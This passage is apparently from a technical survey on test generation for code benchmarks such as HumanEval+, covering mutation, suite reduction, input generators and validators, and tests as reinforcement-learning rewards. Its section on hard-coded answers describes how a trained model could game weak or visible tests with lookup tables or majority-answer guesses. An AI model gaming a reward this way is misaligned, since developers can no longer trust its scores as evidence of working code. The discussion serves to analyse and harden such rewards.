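The greedy method picks test 1 because it catches four programs, leaving only E and F. Tests 2, 3 and 4 each catch one of them, so the method takes test 2 for E and then test 3 for F. It drops tests 4 and 5. The result has one more test than necessary, because tests 2 and 3 alone catch all six programs.

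*How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?* (2025) gives an upper limit on the number of tests needed. The results form a matrix with a row for each wrong program and a column for each test, where an entry is 1 if the test catches the program and 0 otherwise. If the matrix has rank r, then r tests are enough to catch every program that the full suite catches. Any r linearly independent columns will do, because every other column is a weighted sum of them. A program with only zeros in those columns therefore has zeros everywhere, so no test in the suite catches it. In the example, A and B have identical rows, as do C and D. The four distinct rows are independent, so the rank and the limit are both four, although the greedy method needs three tests and the best choice needs two.

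### Three ways to choose

Liu and colleagues tried three kinds of requirement:

- **Branch coverage:** run every branch of the code that the full suite runs. An `if` statement, for example, has one branch for true and one for false.
- **Program mutants:** catch every program mutant of the reference solution that the full suite catches.
- **Wrong samples:** catch every wrong program from a set of language models that the full suite catches.

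The third method would be circular if the set included programs from the model under test. Liu and colleagues therefore selected tests for GPT-4 using only the wrong programs that other models had written. This leave-one-out design imitates testing a new model whose mistakes nobody has seen yet.

The next table shows GPT-4's score on each reduced suite. The test counts include HumanEval's own tests, and the last two columns convert each score into a number and a share of the 20 programs that the full suite rejects.

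| Tests chosen by | Average tests per task | GPT-4's score | Programs rejected | Share of the drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tests only | 9.6 | 88.4% | 0 | 0% |
| Branch coverage | 11.3 | 86.0% | 4 | 20% |
| Program mutants | 11.4 | 82.9% | 9 | 45% |
| Wrong samples | 13.8 | 78.7% | 16 | 80% |
| All three | 16.1 | 78.0% | 17 | 85% |
| Full suite | 764.1 | 76.2% | 20 | 100% |

With all three requirements, an average of 6.5 added tests per task rejects 17 of the 20 programs, and the other 748 tests per task reject three more. EvalPlus distributes the reduced suite as HumanEval+ Mini.

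The choice of tests matters more than their number. Selecting tests by coverage or by program mutants adds fewer than two tests per task in each case, but the tests selected using program mutants reject more than twice as many programs as those selected by coverage. These counts are small and come from one model, so the exact shares could easily differ for another.

### Why coverage does so badly

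HumanEval's original tests already run most of the branches, so the coverage method adds only 1.7 tests per task on average. It leaves out any input that reaches no new branch, no matter how many wrong programs that input would expose.

For example, a reference solution to the `common()` task might compare every element of one list with every element of the other, so that its main branch depends on whether two elements match. The original test `[5,3,2,8], [3,2]` contains matching and non-matching pairs, so it runs both sides of the branch. Adding an 8 to the second list runs no new code, so the coverage method would discard that input, even though it exposes ChatGPT's sorting mistake.

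Newer evidence supports this. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) compares the coverage of model-written test suites with the share of real bugs they detect. For statement coverage, the correlation was 0.37 or 0.47, depending on how the researchers aggregated the results. Squaring these figures shows that, in a linear model, coverage would account for only about 14–22% of the variation in bug detection. Suite size was also only weakly related to bug detection.

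Program mutants are a better guide than coverage because a test has to make the mutant's output differ from the reference solution's, not just run the changed line. But a model may solve the task in a different way and make a mistake that no small change to the reference solution would reproduce. For example, ChatGPT's `common()` sorts a list and then turns it back into a set, a mistake with no counterpart in a solution that sorts last.

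Choosing tests by the wrong samples they catch works best, presumably because language models often make the same mistakes. Tests that caught other models' programs also rejected 16 of GPT-4's 20. This is encouraging for a benchmark that has to test new models, although the other models included ChatGPT, which is from the same company as GPT-4. A much later model might make mistakes that none of the 2023 models made, and HumanEval+ Mini has fewer spare tests to catch them.

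### Was the large pool necessary?

Liu and colleagues could pick the 6.5 useful tests for the reduced suite only because they had already run hundreds of tests on many wrong programs. The reduction shows that most tests are redundant once the useful ones are known. It doesn't show that mutation was mostly wasted effort, because a large pool may still be the practical way to find the useful tests.

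The reduction also doesn't show where the useful tests came from. All 6.5 could be ChatGPT's seeds, or all could be mutated inputs. An easy check would be to label the roughly 1,070 added tests in HumanEval+ Mini by origin. The greedy method would first have to pick the seed whenever a seed and a mutated input meet the same number of requirements, because otherwise it might keep a mutated input that a seed could replace. This would be a weaker check than running the seeds alone, but it needs no new programs.

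A rough calculation suggests where mutation might matter most. Suppose for the moment that tests are independent random draws:

| Share of inputs that expose the bug | Chance that 30 tests catch it | Chance that 764 tests catch it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 26% | 99.95% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 53% |

In the experiment by Kiele and colleagues, a typical bug that the original tests missed caused failures on 10–30% of the extended tests. Thirty tests would nearly always catch bugs this common, and the remaining hundreds would mainly catch rarer ones. If natural mistakes are similar, ChatGPT's seeds alone may achieve a large part of the gain. This is a guess, because a model wrote the experiment's bugs on purpose and the seeds are not a random sample of tests.

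The tests are not independent either. Most mutated inputs are only a few changes away from a seed, so an input and its descendants often catch the same programs and miss the same ones. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) shows with an approximate model that such correlation makes the detection rate level off as a suite grows. A standard formula from statistics gives a feel for the effect. If ρ is the average correlation between tests, n tests carry about as much information as

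n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.1, 30 tests are worth 7.7 independent tests and 764 are worth 9.9, so the extra 734 add very little. With ρ = 0.01, the figures are 23 and 89, and the extra tests are well worth having. Liu and colleagues do not report ρ for HumanEval+, so the formula can't settle the matter.

*HARDTESTGEN* measures redundancy by removing tests at random. On 500 problems from the competition website AtCoder, removing 60% of the official tests lowered precision (the share of accepted programs that are correct) by only 0.63%, while removing 60% of HARDTESTGEN's own tests lowered it by 5.94%. A similar experiment on HumanEval+ would show how many mutated inputs a benchmark needs when nobody knows in advance which are useful.

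Random tests also allow statistical statements about bugs they have not found, as Valentin and colleagues point out for fuzzing, whereas a hand-picked set does not. If a program passes 1,000 independent random inputs, a tester can say with 95% confidence that it fails on fewer than 0.3% of inputs from the same source. With seven inputs, the limit is 35%. The inputs in EvalPlus are related to each other, so the real guarantee is weaker, and it covers only the kinds of input that the mutator tends to produce.

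### How much time does a smaller suite save?

HumanEval+ Mini has 47 times fewer tests than the full suite, but EvalPlus's instructions describe it only as at least 23% faster. The software normally stops at the first failed test, so a wrong program rarely goes through all 764. Most of the functions also run very quickly. Running every test on 200 programs for each of the 164 tasks takes about 23 million test runs, which 64 parallel processes finish in two to ten minutes. For one program per task, the full suite takes a few seconds.

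Bai and colleagues also made a reduced suite, VerinaLite, from their extended Lean benchmark. To reduce it, they used deliberately wrong programs that GPT-5.3-Codex had written to exploit weak specifications, rather than ordinary model mistakes. Seven of these programs are wrong solutions to a list-sorting task. The input `[0,-1,-2,-3,-4]` catches six of them. The seventh reverses the list, which gives the correct output for this input, so the suite needs another input, such as `[2,3,1]`.

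After the greedy method has caught every wrong program, Bai and colleagues keep adding the tests that catch the most programs, up to 50 tests per task. Their suite is therefore larger than a minimal one and catches many of the wrong programs more than once. That seems a sensible precaution against mistakes that none of those programs contain.

The average times for eight models were:

| Suite | Input-output pairs per task | Time to check programs | Time to check specifications |
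|---|---|---|---|
| Verina | 5.9 | 244 s | 1,032 s |
| VerinaPlus | 370.1 | 365 s | 1,860 s |
| VerinaLite | 52.3 | 255 s | 1,427 s |

The models' scores on VerinaLite were close to those on VerinaPlus. VerinaLite saves just under two minutes per model on programs and about seven minutes on specifications. Neither saving is a strong reason to give up the full suite when a researcher runs the benchmark once per model.

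### Training a model to write only useful tests

Another approach is to avoid making the redundant tests at all. In *MIST-RL*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write a short series of tests, each meant to catch something the earlier ones missed.

To see how quickly ordinary model-written tests become redundant, they first had CodeRM-8B, a model specialised in writing tests, produce 20 tests for each HumanEval+ task and ran them on program mutants. The first five tests typically caught over 85% of the program mutants that the 20 tests caught together. Among the later tests, about 60% of the checks covered code where earlier tests had already caught every program mutant.

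They then trained CodeRM-8B further by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and learns to favour those that earn a higher reward. Each new test earns a reward according to its result:

- If the test does not run successfully, the model receives a large penalty and the series ends.
- If the test runs but catches no new program mutant, the model receives a penalty that grows exponentially with the length of the series.
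- If the test catches new program mutants, the model receives a reward for each, with more for those in complex code, plus a bonus for a precise check of the output.

This is close to greedy set cover, except that the model has to write the next useful test instead of picking it from a pool. The results on HumanEval+ were:

| Model | Average tests per task | Program mutants caught |
|---|---|---|
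| CodeRM-8B | 7.61 | 45.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 5.12 | 58.7% |
| MIST-RL | 6.14 | 74.0% |

Both parts of the reward mattered. When Zhu and colleagues stopped taking earlier tests into account, the share of program mutants caught fell to 65.1%. When they removed the growing penalty, the average series more than doubled to 14.2 tests.

The benefit was smaller when the tests were used to choose one of ten real programs that Llama-3-8B had written for each task. MIST-RL's tests led to a correct choice on 48.8% of the tasks and CodeRM-8B's on 45.7%, a difference of five tasks out of 164. With 20 programs to choose from, the difference was two tasks. This fits the result for GPT-4, where tests chosen with program mutants recovered less than half of the drop. A test writer trained on program mutants may become better at catching mutants than at catching language models' mistakes.

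MIST-RL has to write expected outputs as well as inputs, unlike ChatGPT in EvalPlus. When Zhu and colleagues checked what MIST-RL wrote for HumanEval+ against the correct solutions, only 74.9% passed.

MIST-RL's main example is a task that asks whether moving items from the end of a list to the front can sort it. The correct program tries every place to cut the list, starting after the first item. A mutant of this program starts after the second. CodeRM-8B's tests, which include `[3,4,5,1,2]`, all miss the bug, while MIST-RL catches it with `[2,1]`, which has only one place to cut. EvalPlus's mutator could also catch it, without any training, if it deleted the 3 and the 4 from `[3,4,5,1,2]`. That leaves `[5,1,2]`, which can be sorted only by cutting after the first item.

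## When is knowing the type not enough?

The rotation task's only rule for its input list is that no number appears twice. Deleting the 3 and the 4 from `[3,4,5,1,2]` therefore gives a valid input, but repeating the 3 or increasing it to 4 breaks the rule. The invalid results are still lists of integers, so only the input contract can reject them.

A mutated input of the right type can fail to help in three ways:

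- It breaks one of the task's rules, so the contract check discards it.
- It is valid but uninformative, because wrong programs give the right answer on it too. A function that answers yes or no may answer "no" to nearly every mutated input, and so may a careless program.
- It stays too close to the seeds, so the mutator never gets to the size or value where the bug shows.

### Binary digits

The VeriScale task that converts a list of binary digits into a number requires every digit to be 0 or 1. Only 8 of the 1,000 lists of three digits from 0 to 9 meet this rule. Mutation still works well here. The table shows what one change does to `[1,0,1]` under the rules of Bai and colleagues, without ingredient reuse. The mutator picks each kind of change a quarter of the time.

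| Kind of change | Breaks the rule | Has no effect | Gives a new valid list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a digit | 23% | 40% | 37% |
| Append a number | 36% | 0% | 64% |
| Delete a digit | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Reverse the list | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Overall | 15% | 35% | 50% |

The appended number is between −5 and 5, and the mutator turns negative numbers into 0, so 7 of the 11 choices give a 0 or a 1. Reversal has no effect here because `[1,0,1]` reads the same in both directions.

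For any list of binary digits, a single change has at most a 17% chance of violating the precondition. VeriScale makes up to five changes before checking the precondition, so even a five-step mutation has at least a 40% chance of ending up valid.

Length is the weaker point, because five changes can extend `[1,0,1]` to eight digits at most.

### Balanced brackets

A string of brackets is balanced if every opening bracket has its own closing bracket later in the string, as in "(()())". Deleting, adding or changing one bracket in this string breaks the balance, because the numbers of opening and closing brackets no longer match. Reversing the string also breaks it, because the result starts with a closing bracket. VeriScale's rules for lists of characters therefore can't produce another balanced string from this one in one step, and its rules for strings can produce only the empty string.

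EvalPlus does better because it removes or repeats whole substrings. Removing one "()" from "(()())" gives "(())", and repeating it gives "(()()())". The string has 21 substrings if we count each position separately, and the mutator can remove or repeat 5 of them and keep the parentheses balanced. If it chooses uniformly, about a quarter of its changes are valid.

HumanEval's task 6 is to find how deeply each group of brackets in a string is nested. Without ingredient reuse, mutation can't produce an input nested more deeply than the deepest seed. Adding a level takes an opening bracket in one place and a closing bracket in another, and the contract check discards the unbalanced string left after the first bracket is added.

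HumanEval's task 61 asks whether a string of brackets is balanced. Here every string of brackets is a valid input, so the mutator wastes nothing on invalid ones. But consider a wrong program that only counts:

```python
def correct_bracketing(s):
    return s.count("(") == s.count(")")
```

This program gives the right answer for every input that EvalPlus can make from "(()())" in one change. Removing or repeating a substring with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets keeps the string balanced, so the answer is "yes". If the numbers differ, the answer is "no", which the program gets right by counting the brackets.

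To expose a program that only compares the numbers of opening and closing parentheses, a test needs equal numbers in the wrong order, such as ")(". EvalPlus can produce this string in two changes, by removing "((" to leave ")())" and then removing "))". VeriScale's reversal rule exposes the program in one change. The human-written example ")(()" in the task description also exposes it.

### A grid with every number once

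The inputs to HumanEval's task 129 are a square grid and a positive integer k. A grid with N rows contains each number from 1 to N² exactly once. The function must find the path of k cells, moving between neighbouring cells, whose list of values comes first in lexicographic order. For the grid `[[1,2,3],[4,5,6],[7,8,9]]` and k = 3, the answer is `[1,2,1]`.

Under the rules of Liu and colleagues, no single change to the grid gives another valid grid:

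- Removing, repeating or inserting a row means the grid is no longer square.
- Removing, repeating or inserting a number gives one row the wrong length.
- Adding or subtracting 1 turns a number into one that is already in the grid, or into 0 or N² + 1.

Two changes could swap the 5 and the 6, by raising the 5 and then lowering the old 6. But the first change leaves two 6s in the grid, so the loop discards it. Even if the loop checked only after the second change, that change would have to lower one particular number, which has a 1 in 288 chance in a 3×3 grid if the mutator chooses uniformly. Ingredient reuse rarely helps, because any new number it copies into a cell is either already elsewhere in the grid or too large.

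The mutator can still produce many valid tests by changing k, but they add little. The best path always starts at 1 and then alternates between 1 and its smallest neighbour, so a larger k only makes the same pattern longer. In the grid above, the 1 has the neighbours 2 and 4. A program that never checks the cell below the 1 misses the 4 but still finds the 2, so it passes with this grid for every k.

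Nearly every change to the grid is invalid, so a gap in the contract could fill the suite with unfair tests. The EvalPlus developers had to correct this task's contract.

Mutation works on the binary task because changing a single digit can turn one valid list into another. It fails on the grid task because two different valid grids of the same size always differ in at least two cells, so no single change leads from one to the other. Rarity alone doesn't explain the difference, since valid inputs are rare in both tasks.

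### Linked arguments, small languages and dates

The same obstacle appears when two arguments depend on each other. HumanEval's task 160 takes a list of operators and a list of numbers and evaluates the expression they form. For example, `["+","*","-"]` and `[2,3,4,5]` form 2 + 3 × 4 − 5, which is 9. The operator list must be one item shorter than the number list. Adding or removing an item in either list breaks this rule, and the loop discards the result before it can adjust the other list. Every mutated expression is therefore as long as one of the seeds.

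There are only five valid operators: `+`, `-`, `*`, `//` and `**`. Repeating `*` gives `**`, which raises a number to a power. No removal or repetition turns `+` into `-`, but ingredient reuse can if a seed contains a `-`. When a whole expression is stored in one string, a random removal can easily make it invalid. For example, removing the 3 from "2+3*4" leaves "2+*4".

Dates cause different problems depending on the task. Suppose a date must have exactly ten characters, like "03-11-2000". Removing or repeating a substring changes the length, so a single such mutation never produces another valid date. If the function returns the day of the week, the contract rules out all these inputs. If the function checks whether a date is valid, the inputs are fair tests, but a program that only checks the length passes them all.

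Splitting the date into three integers avoids most of this, although raising the month turns 30 January into 30 February. The mutator then changes the day, month or year by one at a time. A program that wrongly treats 1900 and 2100 as leap years gives the right result for every year in between, so a seed from 2000 needs 100 changes to expose the bug.

### What the size of a suite reveals

HumanEval+ has between 12 and 1,100 tests per task, and many tasks have well under 1,000. The median and mean suite sizes imply that the 82 smallest suites average between about 430 and 545 tests.

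A suite may be small because the function has few possible inputs or because mutation keeps breaking the function's rules, and its size doesn't show which. A large suite can still be weak if its tests are uninformative or too close to the seeds. For example, Task 129 could fill its quota just by varying k.

VerinaPlus, the extended Lean benchmark, varies even more in relative terms, from 5 to 705 input-output pairs per task. It also keeps its invalid inputs, averaging 119 per task alongside 370 valid pairs. These figures don't support the conclusion that about a quarter of mutations break a rule.

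The share of mutated inputs that are invalid depends partly on the seeds, because the seed prompt specifies a certain number of invalid inputs and the mutator starts from those as well. Under the rules for binary digits, one change to the invalid list `[1,2,1]` produces an invalid list 87.5% of the time, compared with 15% for the valid list `[1,0,1]`. With the same mutator, an even mix of these two kinds of seed would produce 51% invalid inputs.

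Both counts also leave out the inputs that Lean couldn't classify. The average hides large differences between tasks, since some have no invalid inputs and one has 684. To measure how often mutation fails, Bai and colleagues would have to start from only valid seeds and record the result of every attempt.

### Letting a language model make the changes

Ingredient reuse is the easiest remedy, but it can only rearrange what the seeds contain. A language model can read the task's rules and change an input in several places at once, for example by swapping two numbers in a grid or removing an operator together with a number. ExecVerify (Tang et al.) uses mutations generated by a language model.

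*HARDTESTGEN* has a component that works much like this. GPT-4o reads a competition problem with its sample inputs and writes ten variations, each at most 300 characters. The researchers compared these tests with mutation on 653 problems from AtCoder. They wrote their own version of AlphaCode's mutation method, because its creators had not released the code, and used AtCoder's official tests to decide which programs were correct.

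The table gives results for programs written by two models, averaged over four difficulty levels. Precision is again the share of accepted programs that are correct.

| Tests | Precision, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Correct programs accepted | Precision, GPT-4o | Correct programs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutation | 56% | 85% | 84% | 85% |
| Ten model-written variations | 55% | 96% | 82% | 99% |
| Full HARDTESTGEN | 85% | 94% | 95% | 98% |

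Ten variations were almost as precise as mutation and rejected far fewer correct programs. They wrongly rejected about 0.5% of GPT-4o's programs, compared with 15% for mutation.

This is the most direct comparison with mutation in the literature covered here, but it is limited evidence about EvalPlus. AlphaCode's method changes numbers and characters in a block of text. Competition inputs often begin with a count of the values that follow, so raising that count by 1 makes the whole input invalid. EvalPlus mutates Python values, which have no such count. It also starts from model-written seeds and checks inputs against contracts.

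The main drawbacks of model-made changes are the repeated calls to the model and the small size of the inputs. A model could instead write the mutator. For task 129, a mutator that swaps two cells would keep every grid valid and could run thousands of times without another call to the model. *HARDTESTGEN* suggests that its method could produce such mutators for fuzzers but leaves this untested.

### Programs that generate and check inputs

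The full version of HARDTESTGEN is much more precise because the model also writes programs that generate inputs. *CodeContests+* describes a similar system with two parts, both written by a language model:

1. A generator program takes settings such as the size and shape of the input. The model also supplies about 20 commands that run it with different settings.
2. A validator program checks each input against the rules in the problem statement. If an input breaks a rule, the model receives the reason and revises the generator.

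The validator resembles an input contract, except that a model writes it. The validator can be wrong, so the system first runs it on the sample inputs from the problem statement. If the validator rejects any of them, the model has to repair it. This check can't detect a rule missing from the validator, because the samples satisfy all the rules.

*CodeContests+* includes an example validator that accepts some invalid inputs. In the problem it covers, each country on a map is a polygon, and no two countries may overlap. The validator checks for a corner of one country strictly inside another and for borders that cross. Two identical squares placed on top of each other have neither, so the validator accepts them.

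The researchers ran their validators on the 1.18 million mutated tests in the original CodeContests dataset, and only 67.1% passed, even though AlphaCode's creators had kept an input only if 30 correct programs gave the same output on it. Correct programs can evidently give the same output on an invalid input. The exact figure depends on the validators, which may overlook some rules and misapply others.

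They also tested the two datasets on 1.72 million programs submitted to competitions. The new dataset averaged 25 tests per problem and the original 101, yet the new one had over 80% more problems whose tests reliably separated right programs from wrong ones. Some of the improvement comes from new programs that judge the outputs when a problem has several right answers, rather than from better inputs.

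On more than 4,000 of the 10,166 problems, the original CodeContests tests rejected at least 90% of the correct programs. This is hard to reconcile with *HARDTESTGEN*, which found that the same dataset's tests accepted 86% of correct human programs on 800 Codeforces problems, averaged over difficulty levels. The two studies used different problems and may have treated problems with multiple valid answers differently. Both found that mutation led to false rejects, but at very different rates.

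#### Balancing the answers

Generators can also help when nearly all valid inputs have the same answer. In one Codeforces problem, a program must output how many multiplications by 2 or 3 turn n into m, or −1 if it is impossible. For n = 120 and m = 51,840, the answer is 7. Increasing or decreasing either number by 1 makes the answer −1, so a program that only tries multiplying by 2 would pass all four of those tests.

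HARDTESTGEN has the model list the kinds of answer a problem can have and write a generator for each. For this problem, one generator starts with n and multiplies it repeatedly, so the answer is always a number of steps. Another picks an m that is not a multiple of n. A generator is good enough if most of its inputs lead to the intended kind of answer.

#### What generators cost

With GPT-4o, HARDTESTGEN cost an average of $0.23 per problem. At that price, all 164 HumanEval tasks would cost about $38. But it produced usable tests for only 81.9% of the 32,500 problems attempted. On 6.6% of the problems, all the supposedly correct programs were faulty. On another 5.9%, the programs' outputs differed too much to keep any test, and on 3.7% the system found no valid input.

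The method also needs several human-written solutions, which HumanEval lacks. It runs up to eight of them and requires two that agree on more than 90% of the inputs.

Generators are less reliable when there is no reference solution. *CP-AGENT* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) describes a system that solves competition problems and tests its own programs as it works. A model writes a generator for up to 32 inputs, then writes 16 simple, slow solutions. The system keeps an input only if at least nine of those solutions give the same output.

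This produced at least one test for 39.5% to 70.1% of the problems, depending on the model. Wang and colleagues examined 117 programs that had passed the public tests. The new tests caught 40 of the 51 wrong programs but also rejected 19 of the 66 correct ones, or 29%. The researchers don't report how many of these false rejections came from invalid inputs and how many from wrong expected outputs.

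### Grammars and recorded choices

A grammar is a set of rules for building valid strings. One rule is enough for balanced brackets:

S → nothing, or ( S ) S

A balanced string is either empty, or a pair of brackets with a balanced string inside it and another after it. A program that follows this rule can't produce an unbalanced string. It can also mutate an existing string by replacing a balanced part of it with a newly built one, which adds as many levels of nesting as the tester wants.

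Someone has to write a grammar for every input format, and some rules don't suit grammars. To require that each number appears once in a 3×3 grid, a grammar would in effect have to list all 362,880 arrangements. An ordinary program handles this easily:

```python
def make_grid(n):
    numbers = list(range(1, n * n + 1))
    random.shuffle(numbers)
    return [numbers[i*n:(i+1)*n] for i in range(n)]
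```

This generator makes each grid from scratch, so it lacks the main advantage of mutation, which is that a new input can stay close to an interesting old one. Generator-based fuzzers combine generation and mutation by recording a generator's random choices, changing some of them, and running the generator again. Every result is an input the generator could have produced, so it satisfies all the rules the generator enforces.

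*Generator-Based Fuzzers with Type-Based Targeted Mutation* shows that a generator-based fuzzer can still have trouble reaching the right value. In its example, a program collects images last modified in 2008, and a generator creates image files with random contents and dates. A 100-by-100-pixel picture takes about 40,000 random choices and the modification date about 30, so nearly all random changes affect the picture instead of the date.

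An ordinary generator-based fuzzer produced a file from 2008 in 7 of 20 one-hour runs. The researchers' version, which succeeded in 14 of 20, analyzes the program's code to find that the decision depends on a date, then more often changes the choices that build dates. This requires analyzing the program under test, whereas EvalPlus makes one set of inputs for every program any model may write.

### Inputs large enough to expose slow programs

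Like mutators, language models that write inputs directly have trouble making them large enough to expose slow programs. *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025) scored 15 models on how well their tests revealed faulty programs. All 15 did worse on programs that were too slow than on programs that gave wrong answers. GPT-4.1, for example, scored 20.9 on the slow programs and 42.0 on the wrong ones.

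EvalPerf, the EvalPlus benchmark for speed, uses generators instead. According to *Evaluating Language Models for Efficient Code Generation* (2024), which introduced it, a model writes a generator that takes a scale factor, and EvalPerf then raises that factor exponentially. Doubling the factor each time would take it from 1 to over 100,000 in 17 steps. A mutator that adds one item at a time would need almost 100,000 steps to grow an input from 1 item to 100,000.

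EvalPerf stops when a run exceeds a time limit or uses up the memory, so the largest input depends on the program it runs. *Synthesizing Performance Constraints for Evaluating and Improving Code Efficiency* (2025) applied the method to problems without a standard reference solution, trying both the slowest available solution and a random one as substitutes.

Size alone doesn't always expose a slow program. *HARDTESTGEN* gives the example of adding up the distances from every node of a tree to its root. A simple program walks the whole path for each node. In a random tree the paths are short, so the program is fast enough even with many nodes. The tree has to be a single long chain to make the program slow. *HARDTESTGEN* therefore has the model describe likely bad solutions and write generators for inputs that would make them fail.

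Large inputs can also make tests reject correct programs. On one Codeforces problem with up to 100,000 cities, HARDTESTGEN's tests caught all three slow programs but also rejected the only correct one because the time limit was too tight. EvalPerf is separate from HumanEval+, so its large inputs can't make HumanEval+ reject correct programs.

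## What changes when these tests decide a training reward?

Developers now train many code models by reinforcement learning. A model writes several programs for a task, the training software runs the task's tests on each one, and the results determine the rewards.

*Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) defines the standard reward as 1 if a program returns the expected output on every test and 0 otherwise. Some researchers instead use the fraction of tests passed. Tang and colleagues do this when they train a model to write code, and so do Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) in *Code-A1*, which trains one model to write programs and another to write tests for them.

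### The effect of a wrong verdict

A common training method called GRPO compares programs written for the same task. In the version that Wang and colleagues use, a program with reward R has the advantage

A = (R − μ) / σ

where μ is the average reward in the group and σ is the standard deviation. Training makes programs with a positive advantage more likely.

Suppose a group has eight programs and the reward is all-or-nothing. Two programs are correct, five fail the original tests, and one is wrong in a way that only the added tests catch.

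| Program | Advantage with the original tests | Advantage with the added tests as well |
|---|---|---|
| Each correct program | +1.29 | +1.73 |
| The false accept | +1.29 | −0.58 |
| Each of the other five | −0.77 | −0.58 |

With the original tests, training encourages the wrong program as much as the correct ones, and encourages the correct ones less than it should.

A wrong program can be accepted every time the task comes up, because the same tests keep missing the same bug. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) contrasts such errors with random ones, which average out over training. It cites one study in which random errors in up to 15% of verdicts did little harm to training, and another, on arithmetic, in which systematic false accepts sometimes made training collapse.

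If a test falsely rejects every correct program, all eight programs get 0 and the model learns nothing from the group. The result is worse if a wrong program shares the reference solution's mistake, because the test then rewards it. With HumanEval's original `valid_date` as the reference, a test on 12-31-1999 would reward only programs that wrongly reject the date.

Rewarding the fraction of tests passed doesn't always reduce the effect of an unfair test, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. One unfair test in 1,000 lowers a correct program's reward by only 0.001. But if seven correct programs score 0.999 and one program with the reference's mistake scores 1, that program's advantage is +2.65, the same as if the other seven had scored 0. The unfair test matters less when the group also contains programs that fail many tests, because the standard deviation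 is then much larger.

### Hard-coded answers

Suppose a task asks for the number of vowels in a string, and the prompt shows all three of its tests. This program passes them without counting anything:

```python
def count_vowels(s):
    return {"hello": 2, "sky": 0, "banana": 3}[s]
```

If the mutator shortens "hello" to "heo", the program crashes because "heo" is not in its table. With 97 new inputs like this one, the program passes only 3 of 100 tests, and its all-or-nothing reward falls from 1 to 0.

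The protection is weaker if the model can see the new inputs. If the prompt shows all 100 tests, the model can earn the full reward with a longer table. A length limit makes this harder. Zhang's limit of 640 tokens (short pieces of text) per answer leaves about six for each of 100 entries. Even if the prompt leaves the tests out, the model may have seen them in earlier training, because EvalPlus publishes its added inputs.

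A reward for each test passed weakens the protection too. The three-entry table receives 0.03 instead of 0, and each further answer the model memorises adds 0.01. Training can therefore build the table one entry at a time, whereas an all-or-nothing reward stays at 0 until the table is complete.

Guessing can even get a higher reward than a serious attempt. If the correct output is False on 95 of 100 inputs, a program that always returns False scores 0.95, while one that attempts the task but fails on ten inputs scores 0.90. Mutation often produces test suites with this kind of imbalance.

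Redundant tests cause a related problem, because a fraction-based reward counts each of them separately. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) groups tests by which faulty programs they catch, then filters them so that the suite covers different kinds of error. Similar filtering might help with a large pool of mutated inputs.

More inputs also don't help if the hard-coded program is right on all of them. The MBPP program that recognises only 383 as a Woodall number is still right on 382 and 384, because neither is a Woodall number. The nearest other Woodall number is 159, 224 steps away.

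Small models show little sign of learning to hard-code answers from MBPP's original tests. Zhang searched the incorrect programs that those tests had rewarded and found no signs of deliberate cheating. On the task with the largest persistent group of these programs, all 55 were different. The models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, so this is weak evidence about stronger ones.

### Mutated inputs as questions about programs

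In ExecVerify, Tang and colleagues use mutated inputs to train a model to predict what a given program will output, rather than to judge the program. The correct answer is whatever the program returns, even if the program is badly written. They therefore don't need an input contract or a reference solution, which could be wrong, but only inputs on which the program runs.

They started with 239,992 original instances (each a program with an input) and 239,466 mutated ones, then discarded those that crashed, ran too long or produced very long outputs. This left 201,537 original instances (84%) and 191,463 mutated ones (80%), so they discarded mutated instances only slightly more often.

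Tang and colleagues call their method type-aware mutation and cite Liu and colleagues, but they use a language model, QwQ-32B, to make the changes. They show it the program and ask for new arguments that use at least one value from a supplied list, which is similar to ingredient reuse. They also suggest making strings and lists longer, and they allow the model to change the program itself, which EvalPlus's mutator never does.

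In one example, the program strips letters from the left end of a string and digits from both ends. The original input is " hello world ", whose leading space blocks every removal. The model replaces it with "E2NC97aoEt", from which the program removes every character. The new input is a better question because it runs the code that strips digits. EvalPlus's string rules could not have produced this input without ingredient reuse.

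Many questions were still too easy, so Tang and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter model try each one ten times and kept those it got right at most three times. This left 119,358 of the 393,000. The mutated questions were slightly harder on average. The researchers used 30,000 questions for supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates worked answers, and another 30,000 for reinforcement learning.

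ExecVerify then trained the model to write programs, using unit tests from a different dataset, PrimeCode. These tests may include some of AlphaCode's mutated tests, because CodeContests is one of PrimeCode's four sources, but they don't include ExecVerify's own mutated inputs. Training on unit tests alone raised the model's average score on code-writing benchmarks from 51.0 to 53.9. When the output-prediction stage came first, the score reached 57.1. The mutated inputs in that stage may have contributed to the additional gain, but so may the rest of the stage.

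To test the effect of the inputs separately, Tang and colleagues fine-tuned one model on 15,000 examples drawn from original and mutated inputs, and another on 15,000 examples with a single basic input per program. The first model predicted outputs better on both benchmarks they used, though they show the size of the gain only in a chart. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of mutation from the effect of having several inputs per program, and it involved no reinforcement learning.

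### Generated tests for competition problems

In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) needed stricter tests to train models to write fast programs. They started from AlphaCode's CodeContests, whose tests already include mutated inputs, so their results show what another method can add to mutation.

A language model wrote ten input generators for each problem, and each generator produced 15 inputs. The researchers then ran these inputs through up to ten human solutions that had passed the original tests. They kept a generator's 15 inputs only if at least two solutions agreed on every output.

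What the new tests caught was measured on a random sample of 300 problems, 257 of which had received new tests. The false-accept rate was the share of incorrect human submissions that passed every test.

| | Original tests | With generated tests |
|---|---|---|
| Average false-accept rate | 8.27% | 2.11% |
| Problems with a rate above 5% | 81 | 27 |
| Problems with a rate above 20% | 43 | 8 |
| Average pass rate of "correct" solutions | 99.99% | 89.98% |

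The last row gives an upper limit on false rejects, because some of the rejected solutions had real bugs that the original tests had missed. On one problem, the new tests caught 26 false accepts and rejected only three "correct" solutions, all of them faulty. On another, just 2 of 17 correct solutions passed, mostly because the inputs were so large that the others ran out of time.

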